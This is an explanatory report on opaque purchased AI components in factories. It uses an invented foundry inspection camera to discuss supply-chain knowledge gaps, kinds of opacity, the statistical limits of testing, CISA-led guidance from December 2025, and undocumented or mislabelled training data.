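# Opaque AI components in industrial production: undocumented training data, operator knowledge gaps and protection concepts

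## AI components in a factory and who is responsible for them

Factories increasingly run machines that contain an AI component, meaning a part of a machine or plant system whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by an engineer. Such components inspect products, forecast machine failures, schedule orders and guide robots. Most manufacturers that use them buy them, often without ever seeing the training data, which their engineers might not be able to interpret anyway. A component is opaque when the people who run it cannot find out how it was made or why it behaves as it does. A wrong output from such a component might waste an hour of someone's time in an office, but in a plant it can stop a line, damage equipment, injure someone or send a faulty part to a customer.

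In an invented example, a foundry has bought a camera station to inspect its metal castings. In each shift, 10,000 castings pass the camera, and 50 of them are defective. The supplier took a publicly available neural network trained on general photographs and adapted it with images from its other customers. When the software classes a casting as defective, it sends a reject signal to an industrial controller, which diverts the casting from the line. This is an ordinary application of AI. The OECD's *AI in manufacturing*, a chapter of a study from February 2026, lists castings alongside weld seams and circuit boards as things that AI systems inspect.

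### Operational technology, safety and security

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment and processes. Its main component is the programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that switches and regulates equipment. Many times a second, a PLC reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. In the foundry, one line of that program might open a gate whenever the reject signal is on and a light barrier detects a casting in position. Any automation engineer can read that line and predict what the gate will do, but nobody can read the camera software in the same way.

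Plants also store process values over time, such as furnace temperatures or motor currents, in a database called the historian. Engineers train many industrial models on historian data and later run them on new data from the same database. *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems* (Scaramuzza and Tamburri, 2026) describes the data path from a remotely operated machine that buries power cables in the seabed. PLCs on the machine send their readings to a connector on the ship, which uploads them to an onboard sensor database that is synchronized with a copy in the office. About 650 data channels each deliver one value per second. A factory's path from PLC to historian looks much the same.

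English distinguishes between safety and security, while German uses one word for both. Safety is the protection of people and equipment from physical harm. For example, a light curtain that stops a press when a hand comes too close is a safety device. Security is the protection of systems and data from attackers, such as by putting a password on the engineer's laptop. A security breach can make a machine unsafe, for instance when an intruder alters the program behind the light curtain. But a secure component can also be unsafe. The camera station might pass a cracked brake part because its training images contained no such crack, and a firewall would not prevent this because the failure doesn't involve an attacker.

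### The guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published joint advice titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre. The other contributors were the AI Security Center of the US National Security Agency, the FBI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

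The document has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, its development lifecycle and the training that staff need.
2. Consider whether AI suits the OT task at all, and manage the data, the vendors and the integration.
3. Establish governance and assurance, which includes testing and regulatory compliance.
4. Build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

The fourth principle has two official wordings, "safety and security practices" in the introduction and "oversight and failsafe practices" in the body heading. The section under that heading covers monitoring, human intervention, fallback procedures and incident response.

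The agencies address owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as dams and wastewater treatment plants. Whether a foundry belongs to that group depends on the country and on what it casts, but any other plant can use the advice too. The agencies concentrate on machine learning, large language models and AI agents, which are software that acts on its own initiative, and they say the advice may also suit older statistical and rule-based automation. The guidance creates no obligations, and according to its disclaimer all actions taken under it are voluntary. It is expert advice, not a study. Its worked business case, a system meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, is fictional, and the companies thanked for contributing include several that sell network security products. The guidance is valuable because nine agencies agree on what a careful plant operator should ask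 and do.

### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort a plant's equipment into levels, from the machines up to the offices. CISA and its co-authors assign typical AI applications to these levels, as the following table summarizes.

| Purdue level | What belongs there | An AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, motors, valves | Sensor readings serve as training data for predictive models |
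| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | A small pre-trained model in the controller flags abnormal readings |
| 2: local supervision | Control screens and supervisory systems for one line | A model spots early signs of an equipment fault and alerts the shift worker |
| 3: site systems | Historians, production management | A model forecasts maintenance needs from historian data |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company-wide IT | A language model helps to improve workflows, possibly on data exported from OT |

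Predictive models dominate the lower levels and language models the upper ones, but a single product can span several levels. The foundry's camera, for example, is a field device, but its reject signal goes to a controller on level 1, and its daily statistics may end up on level 3. If the supplier maintains the software remotely, the system also has a connection outside the plant. CISA and its co-authors note that some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need internet access to work, so a plant can acquire an AI component without intending to.

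Whether a component advises or acts matters more than the level. An advising component produces a forecast, an alarm or a recommendation, and a person decides what to do with it. An acting component sends its output straight to the equipment. Scaramuzza and Tamburri's model for a trencher is an advising component. It occupies less than 32 kilobytes, small enough for a microcontroller, and warns up to three minutes ahead of force peaks that could damage the cable. The crew then adjusts the speed. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, the model reached 0.84, which is useful but still leaves the crew to deal with many false alarms and missed peaks. Scaramuzza and Tamburri mention that an automated controller could react to the warning instead, which would make the same model, with the same error rate, an acting component.

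CISA and its co-authors urge caution with AI that directly influences control, since a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. Timing also matters more there, because a late answer can be as bad as a wrong one. The inspection station acts directly on castings, which arrive roughly every three seconds during an eight-hour shift, so a person has no time to confirm each decision. The station can cause harm even though it only moves castings into a bin, because a defective casting that it passes continues with thousands of good ones, and the foundry may hear of it only from a customer. A good casting rejected by mistake stays in the bin, where somebody may look at it again.

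### How a component learns

The network in the camera station is essentially a very long formula. It takes the brightness of every pixel in an image and produces a score between 0 and 1 for "defective". It calculates this score by multiplication and addition, through many layers of intermediate results. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and an image network typically has millions of them. Two networks with the same structure but different weights behave differently, so whoever sets the weights determines the behaviour.

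Training is the procedure that sets them. It needs a collection of images that people have labelled, here as good (0) or defective (1). Write x for an image, y for its label, w for all the weights together and f(x; w) for the score. Training then searches for weights that make the average error over N labelled images small:

L(w) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

The term ℓ is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. For each weight, the training software calculates whether a slight increase or decrease would lower L. It then shifts each weight slightly in that direction and repeats this with further images, often many thousands of times. Nobody writes a rule about cracks or pores. Training produces a file of weights. The station runs on that file alone, so a supplier can deliver a working product without the training images.

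Training lowers the error on the N images in the collection, but as Scaramuzza and Tamburri point out, this does not guarantee a low error on the inputs that the component meets in operation. Lee, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* that models trained on one machine, line or factory often perform poorly on another. A component can also have a high share of correct answers without detecting any defects. If 50 of 10,000 castings were defective, a station that passed every casting would be right 99.5% of the time.

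Somebody has to choose the score above which the station rejects a casting. A lower threshold catches more defects but also rejects more good castings. The threshold is separate from the model's weights and, unlike them, is a single number that a person can read, discuss and change.

Defects are rare, and labelling them takes expertise, so suppliers seldom train a network from scratch. They start from a pre-trained model, which a company or research group has already trained on a large general collection, for example photographs of animals, vehicles and furniture. Such a model already responds to edges, textures and shapes, which are also useful for inspecting metal surfaces. The supplier then continues the training with a much smaller set of casting images, a step called adaptation or fine-tuning. The model in the foundry's station has therefore been trained on public photographs and on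 images of other foundries' castings. Neither collection includes the foundry's own castings, which are made with its own alloy and sand and photographed under its own lighting.

Large language models work on the same principle, but with text instead of images. The difference that matters to plant staff is that the makers usually build in some randomness, so asking the same question twice may produce different answers.

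### How many factories use AI, and for what

Estimates of how many manufacturers use AI vary widely depending on who is asked. The OECD analysed 2024 figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which surveys firms with ten or more employees. In that year, 10.6% of EU manufacturers used some form of AI, up from about 7% in 2021. Only 2.8% of manufacturers used it for production processes, a category that includes predictive maintenance and quality control, and 2.7% used image recognition. In basic metals, the sector most relevant to foundries, 9% used any AI.

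Those numbers are very probably too low by now. Across all sectors, the EU share rose from 13% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, according to Statistik Austria's *IKT-Einsatz in Unternehmen 2025* (2026). In Austria it reached 30% overall and 24% in the producing sector, which includes energy supply and construction as well as factories. However, much of this growth has little to do with machines. A firm that drafts its e-mails with a chatbot counts as a user, as does one with an inspection station. Among Austrian firms that use AI, 73% apply it to recognising and processing text, 25% use it in production or service processes, and 11% use it for image recognition.

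Industry surveys give higher figures than Eurostat. According to Bitkom's *Industrie 4.0* (2025), 42% of German industrial companies already used AI in production and another 35% planned to. Firm size explains part of the gap, because Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, surveys larger firms. Its 2026 survey covered 555 manufacturers with at least 100 employees, according to GTAI's *Industrie 4.0 Goes Mainstream as AI Shows the Manufacturing Way Ahead*. In Austria, 26% of firms with 10 to 49 employees use AI, compared with 68% of those with 250 or more. The wording of the questions may explain another part, and a firm can answer "yes" if it has one pilot machine. In a fuller report on German industry, Bitkom (2025) described practical use as limited so far and strongest in analytics and robotics. Bitkom (2026) found that AI was among the most common digital applications in German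 factories by 2026, along with digital twins and platforms for connected devices.

Another set of Eurostat figures better indicates who knows what about these systems. The OECD reports that fewer than 2% of EU manufacturers developed AI in-house in 2024. About 6% used off-the-shelf commercial products, 3% used systems from external developers, and just over 4% adapted commercial or open-source software themselves. The shares overlap, but in-house development is the exception.

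### From the dataset to the shift worker

Several parties handle a purchased component in turn, and each passes on only part of what it knows. For the foundry's station, the first were the people who collected and labelled the public photographs. They know at least roughly where the pictures came from, but they did not have castings in mind. The model maker, who trained the public network, knows its structure, training procedure and score on general test images, but has probably never heard of the foundry.

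The next party is the supplier, which can be any machine builder, automation vendor or integrator that delivers the AI component. In this example, the supplier knows which casting images it used to adapt the network, who labelled them and how the station performed in its own tests. It may know little about the public photographs, and it may be unable to pass on its other customers' images because they can reveal those customers' products and their faults. A separate integrator often installs the station. Its engineers know the lighting, the conveyor speed and the connection to the PLC, but they usually receive the network as a finished file.

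The plant operator is the company that runs the plant and is responsible for it. The IEC 62443 series of industrial security standards calls it the asset owner. The operator knows its alloys, its customers' tolerances and what happens if a cracked casting gets through. For the AI component, it typically receives a manual, an acceptance test and a contract. CISA and its co-authors want owners to agree explicitly with the AI manufacturer, the OT supplier and any integrator on who is responsible for what throughout the component's life. They compare this arrangement to the shared responsibilities of cloud computing. Such an agreement can assign tasks, but it cannot give the operator information that nobody in the supply chain recorded. Each party's legal duties are a separate question.

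Data can also travel up the supply chain. The OECD observes that a supplier may need a plant's production data to train a system tailored to that plant. CISA and its co-authors warn that a model may retain process measurements in statistical form. The foundry's images could help train a station that a competitor later buys.

The shift worker, at the machine or in the control room, is at the far end of the chain. She knows the castings better than anyone else in it and may recognise a bad batch by its colour or sound. The station gives her a reject lamp and a counter. If the counter jumps from 50 to 400 in one shift, she has to decide whether the castings have become worse or the station has, and most of the information she needs is held by companies she has never dealt with.

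## What makes an AI component opaque, and how it differs from earlier software

Suppose the shift worker phones the supplier after her reject counter jumps to 400. The supplier might refuse to show her the training images because they belong to other customers. It might send a technical file that nobody in the foundry can interpret, or its own engineers might examine the network for a week and still be unable to explain the jump. The station stays opaque to her in all three cases, but for different reasons that call for different remedies.

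### Secrecy, missing expertise and complexity

Opacity is always relative to a person and a question. The usual starting point is the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, which calls a process opaque when a scientist cannot know all the factors that matter for judging its results. In a more practical paraphrase on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026), a process is opaque when the person responsible for a decision cannot follow the steps from input to output in the time available. The same camera station can therefore be opaque to a shift worker who has three seconds per casting and somewhat less opaque to an engineer who has a month and the weight file. On this reading, opacity depends partly on resources, because following the steps takes time and money, and a company may reasonably decide to use the output without following them. The definition also covers much besides AI, including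 other people's minds.

Jenna Burrell's January 2016 article on opaque algorithms in the journal *Big Data & Society* distinguishes three sources of opacity, and most later writers use her distinction. Two of these sources, as quoted by DataEthics, are "intentional corporate or state secrecy" and "technical illiteracy". With secrecy, somebody has the information and withholds it, as the supplier does with its customers' images. With technical illiteracy, the information is available but the reader lacks the training to use it, so a foundry with no data scientist gains little from a weight file. The third source is complexity. The calculation has too many interacting parts for a person to follow, even a specialist with full access.

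*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, a post on the blog digressionsimpressions, credits Burrell with the point that a remedy for opacity should fit its source. A contract can end secrecy, and training or a hired expert can make up for missing knowledge, but these do little about complexity. Herrera, Gama and colleagues (2026) go further in *From Apophatic Interpretability to Accountable Explainability*, arguing that opacity in modern AI is a structural feature of complex models and "not a failure of disclosure". That is too strong for purchased factory equipment, where suppliers do withhold things they know, but it is a useful warning to a plant operator who expects full disclosure to make the station understandable.

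### What an expert cannot read from a network

Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if an expert who inspects it cannot say why, in general, it gives output y for input x, and training-opaque if the expert cannot say how the training data led to the weights. A doctor can justify a diagnosis in the same two ways, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray or by recalling earlier patients with the same symptoms.

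Other authors attribute opacity to five properties of neural networks: their large size, their use of continuous values, their nonlinearity, intermediate results with no defined meaning, and learning from small batches of data in a particular order. To find out which of these matter, Søgaard took models that people can read and added one property at a time. One such model is a small decision tree, a nest of if-else rules learned from data. In his example, the tree puts red cylinders and blue boxes in class 1, and red boxes and blue cylinders in class 0. People can follow four such rules but not a million, so size alone is enough to make a model inference-opaque. None of the other four properties had this effect, and Søgaard found no example in the literature of a small model that was inference-opaque.

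Size makes even simple-sounding tasks difficult, such as checking whether two networks compute the same thing. Reordering the elements of a layer does not change the result, and ten elements can already be arranged in more than 3.5 million orders.

Training-opacity comes from the order of the data. How far a batch shifts the weights depends on their values at that moment. If an engineer trains two copies of a network on the same images in a different order, different images will influence each copy. Developers usually do not record the order, so even if the foundry's supplier has every casting image, it probably cannot say which of them made the station tolerate a certain kind of pore. The images are still useful because they show what the training did not include, such as any casting in the foundry's alloy.

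Søgaard's test rests on judgements about which models people find readable rather than on experiments with readers, and he does not claim to prove that size is the only cause of inference-opacity. His result is still a good reason for a plant operator to ask early how many weights a model has. A model with twelve coefficients and a network with twelve million call for very different treatment, even if both are sold as AI.

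### Explaining a decision and describing the system

CISA and its co-authors distinguish explainability from transparency. Explainability means that a user can understand the reasoning behind an individual decision. Transparency means that the development and operation of the whole system are open to view.

An inspection station can come with explanations of individual rejections but no documentation of its training and testing, or the reverse. Some inspection software colours the pixels that contributed most to a score, which specialists call a saliency map. If the colour lies on a crack, the shift worker can check the crack herself. If it lies on the conveyor belt, she has good reason to suspect the station rather than the castings. The map explains one rejection to her, but she still doesn't know which alloys the supplier trained on or how the station performs in poor light. A data sheet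 with the alloys, cameras and test results would answer those questions but not explain the individual rejection.

Explanations of single decisions also have to simplify. A saliency map replaces a network of millions of weights with one number per pixel, and Søgaard cites research that found such maps unreliable. He compares the problem to summarising a long novel on one page. A shorter summary is easier to read but leaves out more of the book. In mathematical terms, whoever builds a simplified model a of a network o looks for the one that makes this sum small:

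Σ ℓ( a(xᵢ), o(xᵢ) ) + λ · size(a)

The first term measures how much the simplified model's answers differ from the network's. The second penalises the simplified model's size, and λ sets how strong that penalty is. If the network's behaviour is complicated, no value of λ gives a simplified model that is both small and fully faithful. Researchers can sometimes delete 19 out of 20 weights with little loss of accuracy, but a network that started with a million weights would still have 50,000.

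Joseph Cohen and Xun Huan, in their chapter of the roadmap by Lee and colleagues, add the practical condition that people must be able to understand and act on an explanation for it to count as one. CISA and its co-authors list longer recovery times and harder troubleshooting among the problems that poor explainability causes in a plant, and the foundry would face both on the day of the 400 rejects.

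### The argument that AI is different

Before a plant puts a machine into service, somebody assesses what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The case that AI components disrupt this work runs as follows:

1. A risk assessment needs a statement of what a component can do.
2. For earlier control software, the specification and the code supply that statement.
3. Data and weights fix the behaviour of a learned component, and nobody can read the behaviour off them.
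4. The plant operator has neither usable records of the data nor full knowledge of the architecture, meaning the arrangement of the network's layers and connections.

It follows that the assessment lacks inputs it once had. Each of the four premises has exceptions, and they narrow the conclusion.

Assessors sometimes manage without a specification. They have none for a forklift driver, for example, and for a simple sensor they may rely on a failure rate, though this also describes what the sensor can do under stated conditions. An assessor who knows nothing about a component can assume the worst output it could give. This is easy for the camera station, whose only output to the controller is an on/off signal. The protection concept has to settle how far such limits on the output make knowledge of the component's internals unnecessary.

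Plant operators often worked with software and components they could not inspect before they bought any AI. A PLC program may be 25 years old, contain changes by a dozen technicians and have no comments. Drives and sensors run firmware (a device's built-in software), and the manufacturer may never show customers the code. Plants also buy certified safety parts without knowing what is inside. *Künstliche Intelligenz und IT-Sicherheit* (Müller-Quade, 2019) notes that unknown weaknesses are mostly in supplied components, and that many old industrial systems can no longer receive updates.

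In these older cases, however, somebody can still produce the missing statement. PLC programmers often use ladder logic, a graphical language that resembles a circuit diagram. An engineer can read an undocumented ladder program line by line and document it, though this may take weeks. The maker of the firmware has the source code. For a certified part, an independent assessor has normally examined the design, and the certificate records what the part does and under which conditions.

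Reading code is powerful because one line can settle a huge number of cases. A program with 40 on/off inputs has about 1.1 trillion input combinations, far too many to test. But if the only line that opens the gate requires the light barrier to detect a casting, a reader knows that the gate stays closed in the half of those combinations where the barrier detects none. A greyscale image with a million pixels and 256 brightness levels has 256^1,000,000 possible versions, and no line in the network determines the result for every image that shows a crack. Very large conventional programs are also hard to understand by reading, since no one person can follow millions of lines, but programmers divide them into modules that they can specify and check separately, which they can't do with the layers of a trained network.

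**Can nobody read a learned component?** Some learned components are perfectly readable. Suppose an engineer fits a formula to past records and predicts the percentage of porous castings from the melt temperature T in °C:

porous share = 0.4 + 0.02 · (T − 700)

At 700 °C the formula gives 0.4%, and every additional 10 degrees adds 0.2 percentage points. A reader can see that the formula fails at 600 °C, where it gives an impossible −1.6%. CISA and its co-authors distinguish statistical formulas like this one and ladder logic from machine learning, although they count all three as AI in a broad sense. This is one reason why the label "AI" on a product is a poor indicator of its opacity.

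The claim holds for large networks, except that anyone with the weight file and the software can calculate the station's exact score for a particular image. Nobody can extract a general statement such as "the station rejects every crack longer than 5 mm". Engineers also have less mathematical theory to rely on here than they are used to. With the finite element method, a standard way of calculating stresses in a part, they know from theory under which conditions a result approaches the right answer. According to Lee and colleagues, many modern AI models have had relatively little analysis of this kind, so companies often deploy them based on test results alone.

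Operators lack records about an AI component because of purchasing habits, which could change. A supplier can document its data and disclose the architecture, and some makers publish both, along with the weights. The foundry in the example has received neither, and gaps in data records are common enough to need separate treatment. But disclosure would supply only part of what the assessment lacks, because the foundry would still have a network whose workings nobody can interpret.

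The argument therefore holds for large learned models, but not as a claim about all AI and all earlier software. For these models it supports the narrower conclusion that there may be no one in the supply chain who can make the statement the assessor needs. With older components, someone usually knew what a part could do or could find out, even if the plant operator did not know.

The table applies this to five components. An open-weight network is one whose maker has published the weight file.

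| Component | Who can say what it does in general | Main obstacle | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undocumented ladder-logic program | An automation engineer, after reading it | Missing documentation, sometimes missing expertise | Time to read and document it |
| Closed firmware | The manufacturer | Secrecy | A specification or an independent assessment |
| Published regression formula | Anyone who can read an equation | Unknown range of the underlying data | The range of values used for the fit |
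| Open-weight network with documented data | Nobody, although experts can calculate and test individual outputs | Complexity | Tests and partial explanations |
| Language-model assistant | Nobody | Complexity, usually with secrecy on top | Tests, fixed versions, limits on its use |

The open-weight network is the clearest case of opacity because there is still no general description of how it behaves, even though its maker has withheld nothing and experts are free to study it.

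The language-model assistant is harder still to understand. It may have tens or hundreds of billions of weights, its answers may vary from one attempt to the next, and its provider may replace the model without changing the product name. A maintenance technician can ask it why it recommended a new bearing, but the reply is just more generated text. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) argues that a running model has no access to its own inner workings either. The essay also predicts that language models will replace steps in design and production that people could previously follow, and that companies will then redesign whole processes around them. A technician who looked up the fault code, read the manual and checked the vibration record left a trail that a colleague could retrace. If the assistant goes straight from fault code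 to work order, the plant loses that trail, even though no machine on the line has changed. The prediction comes from a philosopher and is not based on factory findings, but it suggests that a plant should examine what a component replaces as well as the component itself.

### Why testing does not replace a specification

A supplier that cannot say in general what its station does will usually offer test results. How much can they show? Suppose the foundry sends n defective castings past the camera and the station catches them all. The true miss rate p need not be zero. If the tests are independent, the probability of n catches in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally look for the miss rate at which such a perfect result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

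(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. The true rate could be higher, but then the chance of a perfect result would have been less than 1 in 20.

The foundry produces 50 defective castings per shift, or 3,000 in 60 shifts. If the station misses none of them, the upper bound on its miss rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A single miss raises the bound to about 0.16%. At 0.1%, the station would let through one defective casting every 20 shifts. This is probably acceptable if the castings are door handles. If they are brake parts, the foundry may want to show a miss rate below one in a million. That requires 3 million defective castings, which would take about 55 years to collect at three shifts a day, every day of the year.

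These figures hold only if somebody knows which castings are defective. In normal production, that requires inspecting all 600,000 castings from the 60 shifts a second time, since defects that the station misses would otherwise not be counted. The foundry can avoid this work by repeatedly sending the same known defective castings through the station, but it then learns more about how the station handles those castings than about how it will handle next month's production.

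The independence of the defects is also doubtful. The 50 defects from one shift may all come from the same worn mould and look nearly identical. In the extreme case, the 60 shifts amount to 60 tests rather than 3,000, and the bound rises to about 5%.

A high average detection rate can conceal poor performance on a rare type of defect. If one defect in a thousand is a hairline crack of a particular shape, a test with 3,000 defective castings would include about three such cracks. Catching all three is still compatible with a miss rate as high as 63% for that crack, even when the overall detection rate is excellent. The result also applies only to castings like those in the test, so it does not cover a new alloy, a different lamp or a trigger that an attacker has planted in the model. A specification, by contrast, covers cases that nobody has tried. When a technician tests a PLC program, she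 confirms what she has already read in the code, but with a network she has to rely on the test because she cannot read its behaviour in the same way.

Better test design helps with some of this. In 2019, Müller-Quade and his co-authors called for methods that automatically generate unusual inputs, so that testers could cover special cases as well as normal operation. CISA and its co-authors recommend starting on test equipment and moving to production only after sufficient trials. They also want plant operators to understand in which states a system can fail, and how its false alarms compare with the number of real faults. The foundry can measure false alarms within a day, because each shift produces 9,950 good castings and only 50 bad ones. If the station wrongly rejects 1% of the good castings, about 100 of them will be rejected along with the 50 defective ones, and two out of three rejects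 will be fine. Missed defects do more damage, but take months to measure even roughly.

### How German industry and standards bodies described the problem

Several German groups raised parts of this argument in 2019. Plattform Lernende Systeme, an expert network on learning systems, published the white paper by Müller-Quade and his co-authors that April for the Hannover Messe industrial fair. acatech's *The race in IT security* (2019) announced it in English and warned that AI systems themselves need protection from manipulation. Müller-Quade and his co-authors called black-box methods problematic in security applications and noted how hard it is to verify the integrity of a dataset with millions of examples. They also compared conventional software, which decides by transparent rules and changes through controlled updates, with learning software, which gives graded assessments and keeps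 updating itself. However, that comparison was about software for detecting network intrusions. The foundry's station, like many industrial products, runs on weights that stay fixed until the supplier changes them.

For connected production, the white paper refers readers to another 2019 publication, by Plattform Industrie 4.0, a German network of companies, associations and ministries. The trade fair Hannover Messe describes a 28-page paper that is probably this publication, written by one of the network's working groups and issued by the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy. It concentrates on generative adversarial networks, pairs of neural networks trained against each other, and their use in detecting malware. Three web searches did not find the paper itself. The description mentions AI as a means of defence but not purchased components that a plant cannot inspect, so the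 paper is weak evidence that German industry had already stated the problem in full.

In 2019 KAN, the German commission for occupational health and safety and standardisation, asked how anyone can assess the conformity of a machine that develops itself further. Such an assessment checks a product against legal and technical requirements, normally before sale, but a machine that keeps learning may later differ from the one that passed. In December 2019 Daniel Schneider of the research institute Fraunhofer IESE spoke at an event of SafeTRANS (2019), a German association for safety in transport systems. According to the announcement of his talk, ensuring and proving the safety of machine-learning components was a largely unsolved challenge. This challenge comes closest to the gap in the risk assessment, and it also applies to components with fixed weights.

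By 2025 AI security had become a standard subject for industry, but how to make models understandable was still unresolved. Bitkom's *Leitfaden KI & Informationssicherheit* (2025) covers attacks on AI, their likelihood and countermeasures. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA, Germany's BSI and other agencies advise plants to explore interpretable models where possible. Tools for explaining other models are mainly meant to help AI developers, and the agencies call it "an open question" whether they would be adequate for OT.

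## Undocumented and incomprehensible training data

When a foundry asks which alloys appear in the training images for its camera station, the supplier may have no record of them, or may have a record but keep it secret. Even if the supplier hands over everything it has, the foundry's staff may not be able to understand it.

### Missing, secret and unintelligible records

A record of the training data may be missing because, for example, an engineer collected the casting images in a folder years ago and never noted the alloy. The supplier then can't disclose the alloys, even if a contract requires it to. It can only ask the foundries that sent the images, or collect new ones and retrain the network. A record may instead be secret, for example if the supplier has a table of images by customer and alloy but has promised those customers confidentiality. The supplier could still tell the foundry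 using the network how many images it has of each alloy, or let an independent expert inspect the table.

A buyer cannot tell whether a record of training data is missing or being kept secret. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on the public repository Hugging Face, classifies both cases as "not disclosed" and has a separate category for vague descriptions such as "web data". It classifies an adapted model only by the data added during the adaptation. A model built on Google's BERT, a language model with published training data, therefore counts as undisclosed if its maker says nothing about the added data. The foundry should read a data sheet in the same way, because a full list of the public photographs does not describe the casting images.

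Too much data can make even complete records unintelligible. If the public collection holds a billion images from the web, one person looking at each for two seconds, eight hours a day, would need almost 70,000 working days, or about 300 years. Sensor data are smaller but harder to interpret. A column headed "F2_TT_0417" may contain a furnace temperature, but only someone with the plant's tag list knows which furnace it is and where the thermometer sits. Scaramuzza and Tamburri found that the data from their cable trencher mixed up "depth" and "elevation". They had to convert every vertical measurement to one of four defined quantities, depending on whether it was measured from the seabed or the water surface and in which direction.

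Synthetic data are harder to judge because they look like real data. The survey *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala et al., 2026) describes how a manufacturer with few defect samples can use a generative model to produce hundreds of realistic variations. A folder of 500 crack images may therefore derive from ten real cracks, and an experienced foundry worker might not notice.

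### From the sensor to the finished model

Suppose one of the supplier's earlier customers makes pump housings, and images of them helped to train the station. The camera there time-stamps each image, the data historian stores the furnace temperature, and the production management system lists the alloy of every melt. Anyone with access to all three systems can work out what a given image shows.

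Some information is already missing at this stage. Many data historians save a new value only when it differs from the last one by more than a set amount, so short spikes can disappear. Time stamps can also mislead. On the trencher, the forward tools sit about 15 metres ahead of the cable guide, so at a typical 250 metres per hour their effect reaches the guide about 3.6 minutes later. Matching the readings by time stamp alone would pair causes with the wrong effects.

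The biggest loss of information often occurs when the data is exported. An engineer at the pump maker copies 20,000 images to a drive as numbered files, but the alloy, furnace temperature and lamp type remain in the plant's systems. The supplier then sorts and cleans the data. In *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026) describe this step at their own company, Liveline Technologies, which uses AI to control polymer processing. Their software rejects 8 to 12% of data packages. It can accept a package if at least 20% of the samples remain after it removes outliers, so up to 80% of an accepted package may be discarded before training. They also warn that outdated acceptance limits can silently exclude valid data.

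Excluding data is normal, provided that it is documented. Scaramuzza and Tamburri built their main model on data from a campaign in mostly sandy soil and left out second passes over the same cable. Their paper explains this, but the buyer of a commercial product has to rely on the supplier to disclose such details.

Next, somebody labels the data. For images, the record should show who labeled them and by which rule. For sensor data, labels often come from work logs, which can be too coarse. The log for one cable covered nearly three hours, but the sensors showed that trenching began many minutes after the logged start. Scaramuzza and Tamburri therefore worked out the active period from the machine's movement.

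The supplier downloads a pre-trained model as a weight file, and the model's name and version are the only link to the photographs it was originally trained on. If a developer renames the file "backbone_v3", that link is lost. Adapting the model then produces another weight file, which contains numbers but no list of images, and the integrator installs it.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced public datasets through models to finished applications and checked for the copyright notices that common open-source licences require users to pass on. Where a dataset came with complete licence documents, 27.6% of the models trained on it kept its notice. Where a model came with complete documents, only 5.75% of applications kept the notice. A copyright notice doesn't describe the data, but the licence requires it and passing it on only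 means copying one file. Detailed data records take more work to pass on, so they are probably lost at least as often.

### Faults that need no attacker

Somebody can corrupt training data on purpose, but incomplete or careless data cause faults without any attacker.

A network may perform badly under any operating conditions that its training data did not include. *Künstliche Intelligenz im Qualitätsmanagement* (2026), a guide from the German car industry association VDA, gives the example of a defect classifier that is trained mostly on data from one production line and does worse on the others. It also mentions data collected only on the day shift. CISA and its co-authors point out that safety-related edge cases are particularly hard to capture. The station's own confidence score is not a reliable warning, because a model can be 99% confident and still wrong, as VDA notes.

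An average can hide such a gap completely. Suppose the station is 99.5% accurate on two alloys that make up 99% of production, and 50% accurate on a third that makes up the remaining 1%:

0.99 · 0.995 + 0.01 · 0.50 = 0.990

| | Castings per shift | Accuracy | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alloys A and B | 9,900 | 99.5% | about 50 |
| Alloy C | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| All castings | 10,000 | 99.0% | about 100 |

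Decisions on 1% of the castings are no more accurate than a coin toss, and they account for half of all errors. Overall accuracy has fallen by only half a percentage point, which a maintenance technician could easily attribute to a dirty lens. To find the failure, someone has to sort the results by alloy, which requires a record of the alloy for each image. The supplier cannot do this if the alloy data was left out when the images were exported.

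The breakdown should also separate missed defects from false rejects. If one casting in 200 is defective, nearly all 50 errors on alloy C are false rejects, and almost nothing can be inferred about missed defects from the figure of 50%.

**Wrong labels.** The effect of a labelling error depends on whether it is random or systematic. Take a large number of cracks that look the same, of which tired inspectors have labelled 10% as good. If the training penalty is the squared distance between the score s and the label, the average penalty for these images is

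0.9 · (1 − s)² + 0.1 · s²

This is smallest at s = 0.9. The errors have lowered the score from 1 to 0.9, but with a threshold of 0.5 the station still rejects the castings. Now suppose the inspectors regard one type of hairline crack as harmless and label every image of it as good. The best score for these images is then 0, and the station will pass every casting with this type of crack.

A test with labels from the same inspectors would not expose the mistake. If they wrongly label 100 out of 1,000 cracked castings as good, a station that reproduces their labels exactly gets a perfect score and lets 100 cracked castings through. A better station that catches all 1,000 appears to have raised 100 false alarms. VDA lists faulty and inconsistent labelling among the typical problems with reference data. Measured error rates from factories are hard to find, so a plant operator has little basis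 for judging a supplier's labels, apart from having a second person relabel a sample.

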